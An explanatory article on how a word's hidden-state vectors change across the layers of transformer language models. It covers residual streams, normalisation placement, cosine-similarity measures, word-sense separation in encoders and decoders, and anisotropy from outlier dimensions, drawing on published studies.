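# How the representation of a word changes across the layers of a transformer language model, and what this shows about information flow

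## What is a word's representation at each layer, and what can change in it?

A transformer language model is a neural network that assigns probabilities to words, usually to the next word in a text. Its input passes through a stack of layers, about a dozen in small models and more than ninety in some of the largest. The model keeps a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers, for each word or piece of a longer word in the input, and each layer changes these numbers. A word's representation at a layer is its vector after that layer. The vector starts out the same wherever the word occurs, then comes to depend on the surrounding text, and the model uses the vector from the last layer to make its prediction.

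People trace information through the layers for several reasons. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) wanted to reverse-engineer models, much as a programmer recovers source code from a compiled program, hoping to explain harmful behaviour and perhaps anticipate it in future systems. Others want to locate a particular kind of knowledge. *Tracing Pharmacological Knowledge In Large Language Models* (2026) reports that simple classifiers could identify a drug's group almost perfectly from the summed vectors of several tokens, but much less well from the vector of any single token. Others use the vectors for a separate task. In *Decoding silent reading from non-invasive EEG* (2026), a decoder has to predict a language model's vectors from brain recordings, so the layer that supplies those vectors must be chosen first.

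### One word in two sentences

Take these two sentences:

- The prisoner paced the cell until morning.
- The biologist watched the cell until morning.

A program called a tokenizer cuts each sentence into tokens, which are whole words or pieces of words. We assume for now that every word here is a single token. *Word Meanings in Transformer Language Models* (Grindrod and Grindrod, 2025) describes how RoBERTa, a widely used model from 2019, stores a vector of 768 numbers, called an embedding, for each of the 50,265 tokens in its vocabulary. The model looks up the embedding by the token alone, so both occurrences of "cell" begin with the same 768 numbers. RoBERTa then adds a vector for the token's position in the sentence, which is also the same for both because "cell" is fifth in each sentence.

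The embedding already carries a good deal of meaning. Grindrod and Grindrod sorted RoBERTa's embeddings, before any layer had processed them, into 200 clusters and found groups for body parts, family relations, sports teams and time zones. Hill (2024), in *Why transformers are obviously good models of language*, proposes thinking of the embedding as a word's typical meaning, which the layers then update towards its meaning in context. "Typical meaning" describes the starting point well enough, because a word's embedding is the same in every context, but it is an awkward idea for a word like "cell", whose prison, biological and spreadsheet senses all share one vector.

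*Technical Manual for a Toolkit for Measuring Contextual Individuation* (Marques, Heitmann and colleagues, 2026) describes a method based on this fact. The method uses occurrences of words like "current" from articles on physics, economics and geography. If the occurrences coincide at the embedding and separate by subject at a later layer, context must have caused the separation, because the word is the same in every occurrence.

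### What a layer adds

Call the vector for one token after *l* layers its hidden state, h(l), with h(0) for the embedding. A model with 12 layers therefore holds 13 vectors for each token. In most current models, one layer makes this change:

h(l+1) = h(l) + attention output + feed-forward output

Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, write it out for the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 3 models. The two additions happen one after the other:

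- a = Attention(Norm(h(l)))
- m = FeedForward(Norm(h(l) + a))
- h(l+1) = h(l) + a + m

Norm stands for normalisation, a step that rescales a vector to a standard size before the next computation.

Attention adds information from other tokens. It computes query, key and value vectors from each token's normalised hidden state. It scores the query at "cell" against the key of each available token, turns the scores into weights that add up to one, and uses them to average the values. A matrix then maps the result into the same space as the hidden state, and the model adds it to the hidden state at "cell". Each layer runs several of these computations, called attention heads, in parallel. If one head at "cell" gives most of its weight to "prisoner" in one sentence and to "biologist" in the other, the two occurrences receive different additions and their hidden states diverge.

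The feed-forward part is a small network that processes each token's vector separately. Its output can still depend on context, because attention has already added information from other tokens to that vector. So its output at "cell" may differ between the two sentences as early as the first layer, even though the feed-forward part moves no information between tokens.

Elhage and colleagues use the term "residual stream" for the running sum of the embedding and everything the layers have added so far. What one layer adds stays in the sum unless a later layer cancels it. They avoid calling this vector an embedding of the token because they think part of it often holds information about other tokens. The hidden state at "cell", for example, may hold information about the prisoner that has little to do with cells. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) explains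 that a head in layer 3 draws on the other tokens' streams as they stand at layer 3. By then "prisoner" has absorbed some context of its own, which the head can also pass on to "cell".

The plain sum holds only for some placements of normalisation. *Peri-LN* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three placements. In the table, x is a token's vector and F is either the attention or the feed-forward part.

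| Placement | Result of one step | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Post-LN | Norm(x + F(x)) | the original transformer of 2017, BERT, RoBERTa |
| Pre-LN | x + F(Norm(x)) | GPT-2, Llama 3.1, Qwen 3 |
| Peri-LN | x + Norm(F(Norm(x))) | Gemma 2, Gemma 3 |

A Post-LN model such as BERT rescales the whole sum after every addition, so its hidden state is not simply the sum of the vectors added to it. A Pre-LN model does not rescale the residual stream itself, so the vectors in the stream can grow much longer with depth.

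Some large models from 2026 no longer use a single running sum. In the DeepSeek-V4 models, the residual stream consists of several parallel vectors per token (DeepSeek, 2026). Each attention or feed-forward step takes a weighted mixture of these vectors as input and writes its output back to each in a different proportion, while a small matrix blends the vectors with one another. DeepSeek-V4-Flash has four vectors per token, so "the hidden state of 'cell'" could mean any one of them or some combination. Kimi K3 departs from the equation differently. According to *Low-Rank Attention Residuals* (2026), its 93 layers form eight blocks, and the input to each step is a learned mixture of at most nine vectors: the embedding, summaries of completed blocks and the partial sum of the current block.

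### Encoder and decoder models

In encoder models such as BERT and RoBERTa, attention at each token can draw on the whole sentence, while in decoder models such as GPT-2 and Llama, it can draw only on that token and the ones before it. This hardly matters in the prisoner and biologist examples, since the word that reveals the meaning comes before "cell". In "The cell divided" and "The cell door slammed", however, that information comes after "cell". A decoder's hidden states at "cell" are therefore identical in both sentences at every layer, while an encoder's can differ because it can use the later words. One workaround for decoders is to feed in the text twice and take the vectors from the second copy, where attention at each word can draw on the full text.

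The two families also learn different tasks. BERT and RoBERTa learn to fill in blanked-out words, so the last hidden state at a position has to identify the word that belongs there. A decoder learns to predict the next token. It normalises the last hidden state and multiplies it by a matrix to get one score for each token in the vocabulary, then turns the scores into probabilities with the softmax function. The last hidden state at "cell" therefore has to produce a high score for "until" or some other plausible continuation. The model uses that state only for this prediction, because attention at later tokens draws on the earlier hidden states at "cell". Information about the cell can remain in the last hidden state, but training favours it only as far as it helps predict the next token.

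Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-based Embeddings*, give an example of two sentences that both end in "done", one about a company merger and one about surgery. Just before the last word, much the same words are likely to come next in both ("done", "complete", "successful"), so the final hidden states may lie close together although the sentences have little in common. This argument is based on the training objective, and the strength of the effect in any given model would have to be measured. Still, it affects practice. For example, the EEG study took its vectors from layer 20 of 32 in Llama-3.1-8B, on the presumption that the last layer reflects expectations about the next token more strongly.

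### Cosine similarity, and three comparisons

Cosine similarity is the usual measure of how alike two vectors are. It is the sum of the products of their matching coordinates, divided by the product of their lengths. For (3, 4) and (4, 3), the sum is 12 + 12 = 24 and both lengths are 5, so the similarity is 24/25 = 0.96. For (3, 4) and (6, 8) it is 1, because they point the same way and length doesn't affect the score. Vectors at right angles, such as (3, 4) and (−4, 3), score 0, and opposite vectors score −1. In *How Does mHC Use Its Residual Streams?*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) compared the four parallel vectors that DeepSeek-V4-Flash holds for each token. Their average similarity from layer 1 onward was 0.404, so the four are far from being copies of one another.

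Work on how representations change across layers uses scores like this for three different comparisons, which readers easily confuse.

Comparing the vector for the prisoner's "cell" after layer 4 with that of the same occurrence after layer 5 measures how much layer 5 changed that vector.

Comparing two occurrences of a word at the same layer, such as the prisoner's "cell" and the biologist's "cell" after layer 5, measures how far apart context has moved their representations by that point.

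Researchers can compare two layers, such as layers 4 and 5, by testing whether both arrange thousands of tokens from many sentences in the same way relative to one another. One method is centred kernel alignment, which scores how closely the pattern of similarities among the vectors at one layer matches the pattern at the other. Another is to fit a linear map from one layer to the other. Csordás and colleagues fitted such maps between the layers of a shallow model and those of a deeper, independently trained one. Direct cosine scores between the two models would have been meaningless because separately trained models do not share a set of coordinates.

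Comparing a vector with its own earlier state can give a very different result from comparing it with other vectors at the same layer. Suppose that after layer 4, the vector for "cell" is (1, 0) in a sentence about a prisoner and (0.6, 0.8) in one about a biologist, so their similarity is 0.6. Layer 5 then rotates every vector by 90 degrees, and these two become (0, 1) and (−0.8, 0.6). Each now has a similarity of 0 with its own earlier state, which looks like a complete change. But the similarity between the two is still 0.6, and the arrangement of the whole set of vectors is unchanged.

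Now suppose instead that both occurrences start at (1, 0) and one layer moves them to (1, 0.3) and (1, −0.3). Each has a similarity of 0.96 to its earlier state, so the layer seems to have done little, but the similarity between them drops from 1 to 0.83. So even if the upper layers barely change a token's vector, that is not evidence that the senses of a word have stopped separating there.

To find out which properties can be read from a vector, researchers train a probe, a small classifier that predicts a property such as tense or word sense from hidden states. Suppose all the prison occurrences lie near (10, 1) and all the biological ones near (10, −1). The cosine similarity between the groups is 0.98, but the sign of the second number still tells them apart. For this reason, Marques and colleagues treat how similar vectors are and which properties can be read from them as separate questions.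 A trained probe may find a distinction that is barely visible in the overall geometry, and even a perfect probe doesn't show whether the model uses what the probe found.

### Choosing which vector to take

All of these measurements depend on which vector is taken to represent the word. Tokenizers split long or rare words into pieces, and the EEG study represented "corkscrew" by the vector for its last piece, "crew". *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) also uses the last piece, while Tikhomirova and Wulff (2026), in *Where meaning lives*, average all the pieces, and other work uses the first. There is a good argument for using the last piece in a decoder, because only there can attention draw on the entire word. The same choice seems odd at the embedding, where the vector is just the vocabulary entry for "crew" and contains nothing about the rest of the word. *Subword Pooling Makes a Difference*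 (2021) found that the gap between first and last piece is larger in lower layers.

Many tokenizers store a word differently depending on whether a space comes before it, so a search for the string "cell" among the tokens can miss occurrences. Marques and colleagues instead find the right token by matching character positions in the original text.

The vector can also be taken before or after normalisation. Pre-LN models apply one more normalisation after the last layer. For GPT-2 and Llama, the Transformers software library returns the last layer's vectors after that step, but the vectors of the layers below without it. Normalisation multiplies each coordinate by its own learned factor, so it can change a vector's direction as well as its length. A jump in cosine similarity at the last layer may therefore come entirely from this extra normalisation.

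The last choice is what text to put around the word. Tikhomirova and Wulff compared three options: the word alone, the word in the fixed question "What is the meaning of the word [word]?", and the average of its vectors over 50 sentences sampled at random from a web corpus. They were predicting human ratings of words, such as how concrete or how pleasant a word is. An average suits that task because the ratings apply to the word in general. For "cell", though, the average would mix the prison and biology senses in whatever proportion the corpus contains them, so it can't be used to study how the two senses separate. The choice among the three options also shifted the layers at which the ratings were easiest to predict, about as much as switching models did.

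## Do the occurrences of one word grow apart with depth?

All occurrences of "cell" start from the same embedding, so apart from differences in position their cosine similarity begins at 1, and context can only lower it. In the best-known account, *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?*, Ethayarajh (2019) reported that the occurrences of a word became less alike at higher layers in three language models of the time. In newer measurements of several recent decoders, however, the senses of a word separate up to some layer and then move part of the way back together. One of the headline figures from the 2019 paper also doesn't fit the formula printed beside it.

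### Three measures from 2019

Take a word w with n occurrences and call their hidden states at one layer v₁ to vₙ. Self-similarity is the average cosine similarity over all pairs of different occurrences:

SelfSim(w) = 1/(n² − n) × Σ cos(vᵢ, vⱼ), summed over all i ≠ j

Self-similarity is an average over pairs, so different arrangements of a word's occurrences can have the same score. Suppose a word has three occurrences whose vectors point at 0, 20 and 90 degrees. The pairs are 20, 70 and 90 degrees apart, with cosines of 0.94, 0.34 and 0, so the self-similarity is 0.43. Three vectors that were each about 65 degrees from the other two would have the same score, although no two would be close together and none would be an outlier.

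Intra-sentence similarity compares the different words of one sentence. With v₁ to vₙ now standing for the words of sentence s, and m for the mean of their vectors:

IntraSim(s) = 1/n × Σ cos(m, vᵢ)

Ethayarajh used intra-sentence similarity to interpret low self-similarity. The vectors for the two occurrences of "cell" might separate because all the word vectors in each sentence move towards a common direction, which would bring "cell" closer to "prisoner" and "paced". Intra-sentence similarity would then be high. If both measures are low, each word's vector is specific to its context but still distinct from its neighbours' vectors.

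Maximum explainable variance, or MEV, goes back to the occurrences of one word. Put their vectors side by side as the columns of a matrix, and let σ₁, σ₂ and so on be the singular values of that matrix, largest first:

MEV(w) = σ₁² / (σ₁² + σ₂² + …)

Geometrically, MEV is the share of the vectors' total squared length that lies along the straight line through the origin closest to all of them. If the occurrences all point the same way, MEV is 1, and a static vector, which is the same for the word in every context, could replace them, apart from differences in length. In the three-vector example, the squared singular values are 2, 1 and 0, so MEV is 2/3, or 0.67.

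Ethayarajh applied the measures to BERT and GPT-2, with 12 layers each, and to ELMo, a 2018 model with two recurrent layers instead of a transformer. The sentences came from the SemEval Semantic Textual Similarity tasks of 2012 to 2016, in which many words recur. For example, "dog" appears in a sentence about a panda dog running on a road and in another about a dog trying to get at some bacon. Ethayarajh left out words that appeared in fewer than five different contexts, and subtracted from each measure its value for randomly sampled words, because hidden states can point in similar directions even for different words (anisotropy).

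After this subtraction, average self-similarity fell with depth in all three models. It fell furthest in GPT-2, whose last layer Ethayarajh described as almost maximally context-specific. Words such as "the", "of" and "to" had among the lowest self-similarity. These words have few senses, so Ethayarajh concluded that the variety of contexts a word appears in matters more than how many meanings it has. Intra-sentence similarity rose with depth in ELMo, fell in BERT but stayed above the level for random words, and stayed close to that level in GPT-2.

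In *Lost in Context?*, Wang and Zhang (2022) measured average cosine similarities in GPT-2's last layer of 0.99 between occurrences of the same word in the same sense and 0.97 between random words. The occurrences point in almost the same direction, but subtracting the random-word average leaves an adjusted score of 0.02, which would suggest extreme sensitivity to context. Because cosine similarity can't exceed 1, the adjusted score couldn't have exceeded 0.03 however the model used context. When random words become nearly parallel, adjusted self-similarity must therefore approach zero or fall below it, and this alone may explain part of its fall with depth.

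### Can one fixed vector replace a word's occurrences?

In a post for the Stanford AI Lab, Ethayarajh asked whether BERT has one vector for "mouse" the rodent and another for the computer device, or a different vector for every context. The answer relied largely on MEV. According to the paper, a static vector could explain no more than 5% of the variance in a word's occurrences, on average, in any layer of the three models. Ethayarajh took this as evidence against one vector per sense.

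A short calculation shows that the 5% can't be what the formula gives. Let all n vectors have length 1, and let u be a direction, also of length 1. The share of the total squared length that lies along u is the average of (u · vᵢ)². MEV is the largest value this average can reach for any u, so every particular choice of u gives a lower bound on it. Choose the direction of the mean vector m. The average of u · vᵢ is then the length of m, and an average of squares is never smaller than the square of the average, so MEV is at least |m|². That squared length is in turn the average of all n² cosines among the vectors. Of these, n compare a vector with itself and equal 1, while the others average to the self-similarity. Hence:

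MEV(w) ≥ |m|² = 1/n + (1 − 1/n) × SelfSim(w)

Here SelfSim is the raw score, before any subtraction. For the three vectors at 0, 20 and 90 degrees, the bound is 1/3 + 2/3 × 0.43 = 0.62, just below the exact value of 0.67. If the vectors differ in length, the same bound holds with an average of the cosines that gives longer vectors more weight.

The bound should also be fairly tight in practice. Wang, Dong and Shang (2021) found in *"Average" Approximates "First Principal Component"?* that the average of a set of contextual vectors points in almost the same direction as the first principal component of the matrix with those vectors as columns. This was true even in a model with random, untrained weights.

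The raw MEV figures in Ethayarajh's paper seem too low. The averages are below 5% in every layer of ELMo and BERT, and around 30% in layers 2 to 11 of GPT-2. But the same paper gives an average cosine similarity of roughly 0.6 between random words in layers 2 to 8 of GPT-2, and occurrences of one word are more alike than random words, so MEV in those layers should be at least 60% if the vectors have similar lengths. In BERT's last layer, Wang and Zhang found an average similarity of 0.67 between occurrences in the same sense, which would put MEV near 67% or higher for a word with one sense. The number of occurrences also limits how low MEV can be. With n occurrences there are at most n non-zero singular values, and the largest squared value can't be smaller than the average one, so MEV is at least 1/n whatever the vectors' lengths. A word with five contexts therefore has an MEV of at least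 20%, and a word needs more than twenty contexts to fall below 5%.

So either these figures must have come from something other than the printed formula, or the vectors' lengths must have varied enormously. The calculation may have included centring, which means subtracting the word's mean vector from each occurrence before looking for the best line. Standard principal component analysis includes this step, but it appears in neither the paper's formula nor its text.

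Centring can change MEV greatly. Suppose a word has 100 occurrences, all of length 1, and every pair has a cosine of 0.6 because the occurrences share one component and otherwise differ in 100 unrelated directions. The printed formula gives an MEV of 60.4%. Centring removes the shared component and leaves the rest spread evenly over 99 directions, so the best line accounts for 1%. Finding the line without centring, but then measuring how much the occurrences vary along it around their mean, would give 0%, because every occurrence has the same shared component. The paper doesn't make clear which calculation produced the numbers. Centring also changes what the score means. A centred score of 1% would mean that the occurrences deviate from their mean in many directions, but a static vector could still capture most of each occurrence.

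Subtracting the random-word baseline also changes what the headline 5% means. It is the percentage for a word's own occurrences minus the percentage for random words, so reading it as a share of the variance is misleading. In GPT-2's last layer, the cosines are 0.99 for occurrences of the same word and 0.97 for random words. The best single vector for a word would therefore account for about 99% of the squared length, and the best single vector for all words for about 97%, again if lengths are similar. The adjusted score would be about two percentage points, even though a static vector would score almost perfectly before the adjustment.

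Another of Ethayarajh's results is hard to reconcile with the idea that static vectors capture almost nothing. Ethayarajh took the first principal component of each word's occurrences as a new static vector and tested it on standard benchmarks. The vectors from BERT's first layer scored 0.315 on SimLex999, a benchmark of human similarity judgements, compared with 0.194 for GloVe and 0.239 for FastText, two established sets of static embeddings. The vectors from GPT-2's last layer scored only 0.140. A direction found after centring describes how a word's occurrences differ from one another, so it would probably be a poor representation of the word's general meaning. The good scores therefore suggest that Ethayarajh found these directions without centring, so the mixed procedure remains a plausible explanation for the low percentages.

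Intra-sentence similarity (IntraSim) also depends on the length of the mean vector. For vectors of length 1, it equals |m|, the square root of the bound above with the average cosine between the sentence's words in place of SelfSim. Comparing each word with a mean that includes it inflates the score. For example, fifteen unrelated words with an average cosine of 0.47, Wang and Zhang's figure for random words in BERT's last layer, have an IntraSim of 0.71. Ethayarajh adjusts IntraSim by subtracting the average cosine between random words, which still leaves a score of 0.24 for these unrelated words. Ethayarajh reported adjusted scores above 0.20 in all but one layer of ELMo and BERT. Scores of this size are therefore not evidence that words in the same sentence are more alike than words from different sentences.

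The remaining evidence against one vector per sense comes from words like "the", and it is decent evidence. If a model stored one vector for each sense, all occurrences of a word with a single sense would have the same vector, and they clearly don't. This doesn't show how much of the variation in a word like "mouse" comes from its different senses. Measuring that requires occurrences with sense labels.

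### Does word sense account for the variation?

Wang and Zhang computed average cosine similarities in the last layer of seven models, using a corpus in which annotators had labelled 273,815 words with their senses. The table's middle column compares different words that share a sense, such as "levels", "layers" and "strata" for depths of meaning. DeBERTa is a later relative of BERT.

| Model | Same word, same sense | Different words, same sense | Random words |
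|---|---|---|---|
| ELMo | 0.45 | 0.29 | 0.17 |
| BERT | 0.67 | 0.62 | 0.47 |
| DeBERTa | 0.79 | 0.72 | 0.62 |
| RoBERTa | 0.91 | 0.85 | 0.80 |
| GPT-2 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.97 |

In BERT, two different words with the same sense are almost as similar as two occurrences of one word with that sense. Wang and Zhang also replaced the word with BERT's marker for a blank, so the model had only the context to use. Similarity within a sense dropped only from 0.67 to 0.64. However, all the blanks start from the same embedding, which could make them similar in any context, so this result doesn't show that the similarity comes almost entirely from context. Showing that would require a comparison with random blanks, but Wang and Zhang compared them with random ordinary words.

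Variation within a single sense can be large. In BERT, occurrences of "neurotic" had an average similarity of only 0.386, even though two of the three example sentences that Wang and Zhang print contain the phrase "neurotic symptoms". Occurrences of "microscopically" averaged 0.996. The printed examples for this sense and the two others listed with the highest scores all begin with the word being compared. This fits Wang and Zhang's more general finding that the first words of different sentences tend to have similar vectors, which means two occurrences can be close because of their position in the sentence.

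The table doesn't compare occurrences of the same word in different senses, which would answer the question directly. Ma, Xie and colleagues (2025) made this comparison in *Exploring Layer-wise Representations of English and Chinese Homonymy in Pre-trained Language Models*, using 21 models, 100 English homonyms (words with unrelated meanings, like "bank") and a set of Chinese ones. They had language models write ten sentences for each of a word's two meanings, and experts checked the sentences. For every layer, they compared the angle between occurrences with the same meaning to the angle between occurrences with different meanings. If same-meaning pairs are on average 40 degrees apart and different-meaning pairs are 55 degrees apart, the disambiguation score is 15 degrees, before a correction.

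The correction matters because sentences about money resemble one another in vocabulary and topic, so that any two words from them may have similar vectors, whatever "bank" does. Ma and colleagues therefore measured how similar random words are within each set of ten sentences and between the two sets, and subtracted these values. What remains is closer to an effect of the word's own meaning. These are the best layers for some of the models on the English words:

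| Model | Type | Depth of the best layer | Score (degrees) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | encoder | 58% | 18.5 |
| BERT-large | encoder | 63% | 20.8 |
| RoBERTa-base | encoder | 92% | 11.4 |
| DeBERTa-v3-large | encoder | 50% | 25.3 |
| GPT-2 | decoder | 75% | 9.6 |
| GPT-2 XL | decoder | 100% | 15.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | decoder | lowest third | 16.9 |

So meaning accounts for part of the variation in all of these models, but at very different depths. No layer was best in general, even among encoders. DeBERTa-v3-large, with 434 million parameters, separates the meanings more clearly than a Llama model with eight billion. One likely reason is that the Llama model cannot use the words that come after the target word. Most models scored much lower on Chinese words. The best Qwen2.5 score, for example, was 15.1 degrees in English and 7.0 in Chinese.

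*Technical Manual for a Toolkit for Measuring Contextual Individuation*, which studies words like "current" in physics, economics and geography articles, uses a different score, the silhouette coefficient. When comparing two subjects, let a be an occurrence's average distance to the other occurrences from its own subject, and b its average distance to those from the other subject. Its silhouette is (b − a) divided by the larger of a and b. With a = 0.2 and b = 0.5, the score is 0.6. A negative score means the occurrence is closer to the other group. The score stays the same if a layer halves all the distances, which is an advantage over raw cosine similarity when layers differ in how crowded their vectors are.

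Marques and colleagues compute the score for two subjects at a time. With three or more, the standard silhouette takes b from the nearest other group only. If the physics and geography occurrences lay close together, both would score badly while economics looked unusually well separated, so the scores would depend on which subjects were chosen. They also measure separation using the full vectors at every layer rather than a two-dimensional plot.

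Their manual describes the method but reports no results. The method uses the subject of an article as a stand-in for the sense of the word. This is a weakness because the occurrences of a word with one meaning, say "large", might also separate by subject, since physics articles differ from economics articles in many ways. Running the same test on a few such words would show how much of the separation comes from topic alone.

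### Where in a layer do the occurrences separate?

Attention is the step that brings in other tokens, so one would expect its output to differ between contexts. In *Where exactly does contextualization in a PLM happen?*, Vijayakumar, Ostermann and colleagues (2023) looked for such differences in BERT using three vectors from every layer: the output of self-attention, the intermediate activations of the feed-forward part, and the output of the whole layer. They compared each vector across pairs of sentences containing the same ambiguous word. Average cosine similarity was 0.63 for self-attention, 0.73 for the activations and 0.86 for the layer output. All three averages fell towards the upper layers, were lowest at layer 9, and rose again at the end.

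Vijayakumar and colleagues concluded that contextualisation is strongest and appears earliest in self-attention. But one would expect their numbers from the way a layer adds the output of attention to its input. Suppose two occurrences of a word enter a layer with the same vector, (2, 0, 0), and attention adds (0, 1, 0) to one and (0, 0, 1) to the other. The additions have a cosine of 0. The sums, (2, 1, 0) and (2, 0, 1), have a cosine of 0.8, since both still contain the shared vector. The layer output contains all the contextual difference, but as a smaller part of the whole. Consistent with this, the layer output kept an average similarity of 0.52 to the word's static embedding, against 0.008 for the output of self-attention. The data were also narrow, because the ambiguous word came second in every sentence, after "The". All the useful context came later, so the same test wouldn't work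 on a decoder.

### Do the senses move back together in decoders?

In the Word-in-Context benchmark, the task is to decide whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Liu, Kong and colleagues (2024) used it in *Fantastic Semantics and Where to Find Them* to test each of the 32 layers of a Llama 2 model. They counted the meanings as the same if the cosine similarity between the word's two hidden states was above a threshold. They set the threshold separately for each layer on 638 sentence pairs and measured accuracy on 1,400 others. Guessing gives 50%, and people reach about 80%.

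Accuracy peaked at 63.6% in layer 11 with the plain sentences, and at 68.1% in layer 8 when each sentence was fed in twice as a workaround. With the plain sentences, accuracy was lower for verbs than for nouns, and a larger share of verbs stood at the very beginning of a sentence (19.2% against 14.3%), where a decoder has no context. BERT-large reached 71.0% at layer 22 of 24.

In both versions, Llama 2's accuracy rose through the lower layers and then declined, although it stayed above chance to the end. Liu and colleagues suggest that the lower layers compute the current word's meaning and the upper layers predict the next word. To support this, they tested the vector from the token just before the target word in the second copy, where the model has to predict that word, and found that accuracy kept rising with depth. Their interpretation is reasonable, but they tested only one decoder,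 and the decline shows only that cosine similarity with a threshold separates the senses less well in the upper layers.

Newer decoders show a similar curve. Scott, Pat and Liesaputra (2026), in *Divergent large language model predictions from convergent representations in ambiguous word pairs*, compared sentence pairs for about 160 homonyms per model and about 90 words whose newer sense grew out of an older one, such as "cloud" for weather and for data storage. The table gives the cosine distance (1 minus the cosine similarity) between the two occurrences of a homonym, averaged over groups of layers. The GPT-2 figures are means, and the others are medians.

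| Model | Early layers | Middle layers | Late layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 0.069 | 0.215 | 0.167 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.48 | 0.55 | 0.48 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.38 | 0.63 | 0.42 |

Words with related senses followed the same course. In Qwen2.5-32B the distance rose sharply again in the last layer, to about 0.50. The size of the drop in Qwen is stronger evidence than the significance tests for differences between groups. Those tests add little because the boundaries between the groups were drawn after the curves had been examined.

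It is less clear whether these distances measure word sense. In one example pair, "The bank of the river was muddy" and "I need to go to the bank to deposit money", the words that reveal the meaning come after "bank", so any difference between a decoder's two vectors at "bank" comes from the earlier words and the position. Other pairs, such as one with "grizzly bear" and "couldn't bear", have informative words before "bear".

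To control for word order, Scott and colleagues measured how far apart the two occurrences of "cat" are in Llama-3.2-3B when it reads "The cat chased the mouse" and "The mouse chased the cat", and did the same for other reordered sentences. The median distance was 0.22 in the middle layers, against 0.55 for the homonyms, and the homonyms were further apart at every layer, so word order alone can't explain their separation. However, reordered sentences contain the same words, so this control doesn't test whether the homonyms separate because their sentences differ in vocabulary and topic as well as sense. A further control would compare different sentences that use a word in the same sense, as Ma and colleagues' score does.

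Their results help show which of these late declines are real. In GPT-2, the distance drops in layers 9 to 11, where Ethayarajh found that all words, related or not, rapidly become more similar. Two senses of a word would therefore move closer there even if the model did nothing specific to them. With Ma and colleagues' correction for random words, GPT-2's best layer is the 9th of 12, and the two largest GPT-2 models separate homonyms best in their final layer. So the evidence that senses move back together is weak for GPT-2 models. For Llama 3 and Qwen2.5, the corrected scores still rise early and then fall, so a general crowding of the vectors can't explain the decline.

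The same pattern appears in an older Llama model and, unexpectedly, in an encoder. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) reports a ratio, based on cosine similarity, that falls as a word's senses separate. In LLaMA-2-13B, which has 40 layers, the ratio falls from 0.91 at layer 0 to 0.26 at layer 10, then rises to 0.48 by layer 20. In ELECTRA, an encoder trained to detect replaced words, it falls from 0.69 to 0.25 at layer 6, then rises to 0.54 at layer 11. In BERT, another encoder, the ratio is lowest at the last layer, at 0.21. Because ELECTRA also attends to later words, attending only to earlier words can't fully explain the pattern. The training task may matter more, since ELECTRA's last layer has to show whether a word is original or a replacement, and the word's exact sense may be of little use by then.

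A model can still distinguish two occurrences of a word when their vectors move closer together in the upper layers. In all three of Scott and colleagues' models, the next-word predictions for the two contexts grew further apart as the vectors moved closer. Scott and colleagues had kept only pairs whose final predictions clearly differed, so some divergence at the end was certain. Even so, the result shows that a fairly small angle between two late hidden states can be enough for very different predictions.

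## How far do a few extreme dimensions produce the pattern?

If hidden states pointed in every direction equally often, two random tokens would have a cosine similarity of about 0 on average. In most transformer language models the average is well above 0, which researchers call anisotropy. This complicates any claim that occurrences of a word become less similar in deeper layers, because their similarity depends partly on their being the same word and partly on what all tokens at that layer have in common.

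Ethayarajh corrected for this by subtracting the average similarity of random tokens, b, from a word's self-similarity, s. The sign of the difference shows whether a word's occurrences are more or less alike than random tokens. If s is 0.95 and b is 0.99, they are less alike, even though 0.95 looks high. The size of the difference is hard to compare between layers because its maximum, 1 − b, varies by layer and is only 0.03 in GPT-2's last layer.

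One could instead divide s − b by 1 − b, the largest value it can take, so that a word whose vector never changes scores 1. In the last-layer averages that Wang and Zhang reported, s and b are 0.67 and 0.47 for BERT and 0.99 and 0.97 for GPT-2. Subtraction gives 0.20 for BERT and 0.02 for GPT-2, so GPT-2 seems far more contextual. Division gives 0.38 and 0.67, which reverses the order. Because the averages are rounded, GPT-2's ratio could be anywhere between 0.40 and 0.86, but even the lowest value is no smaller than BERT's.

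### Splitting cosine similarity by dimension

Cosine similarity is a sum with one term for each coordinate, so it is possible to calculate how much each dimension adds. Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, defined the contribution of dimension i to the similarity of two vectors u and v as:

CCᵢ(u, v) = uᵢvᵢ / (|u| |v|)

The vectors (3, 4) and (4, 3) have a cosine similarity of 0.96, and each dimension contributes 12/25 = 0.48 of it. A layer's anisotropy is the sum of all the dimensions' contributions, averaged over many random pairs of tokens. If every dimension in a 768-dimensional model contributed equally, each would account for 0.13% of the total.

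Timkey and van Schijndel ran 85,000 tokens of Wikipedia text through GPT-2, BERT, RoBERTa and XLNet, a 2019 model trained to predict the words of a sentence in varying orders. All four have 12 layers and 768 dimensions. They sampled 500,000 pairs of tokens from each layer, removed the dimension that contributed most to the similarity scores, recalculated the scores, and squared the correlation between the old and new ones. The resulting r² measures how much of the variation in similarity between pairs the other 767 dimensions account for, from 0 (none) to 1 (all).

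| Model and layer | Average similarity of random tokens | Share from the top dimension | r² after removing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, layer 12 | 0.885 | 76.3% | 0.819 |
| BERT, layer 11 | 0.506 | 88.4% | 0.046 |
| RoBERTa, layer 12 | 0.745 | 66.3% | 0.566 |
| XLNet, layer 11 | 0.981 | 99.6% | 0.124 |
| XLNet, layer 12 | 0.884 | 97.3% | 0.028 |

In Word2Vec, an older set of static embeddings, the top dimension supplied only 3% of a much lower average cosine similarity. Timkey and van Schijndel concluded that anisotropy in the four transformers comes from a few outlier dimensions, which they call "rogue", rather than from the whole space. For example, dimension 667 in XLNet's last layer has a mean of 180, while the other coordinates average −0.084 with a standard deviation of 0.77. For a typical token, the squares of those 767 coordinates add up to about 460, against 32,400 for dimension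 667.

The last two columns of the table measure different problems. If a coordinate were 100 for every token, all similarities would be close to 1, but the small differences between them would still come from the other coordinates. Comparisons between pairs become misleading when a large coordinate also varies from token to token. In BERT's layer 11, which pairs of tokens look alike depends almost entirely on one of the 768 dimensions. In GPT-2's last layer, it depends on a few dimensions, since r² is still 0.819 without the top one but falls to 0.232 without the top three. Removing several dimensions changes almost nothing in the input embeddings of GPT-2, BERT and XLNet.

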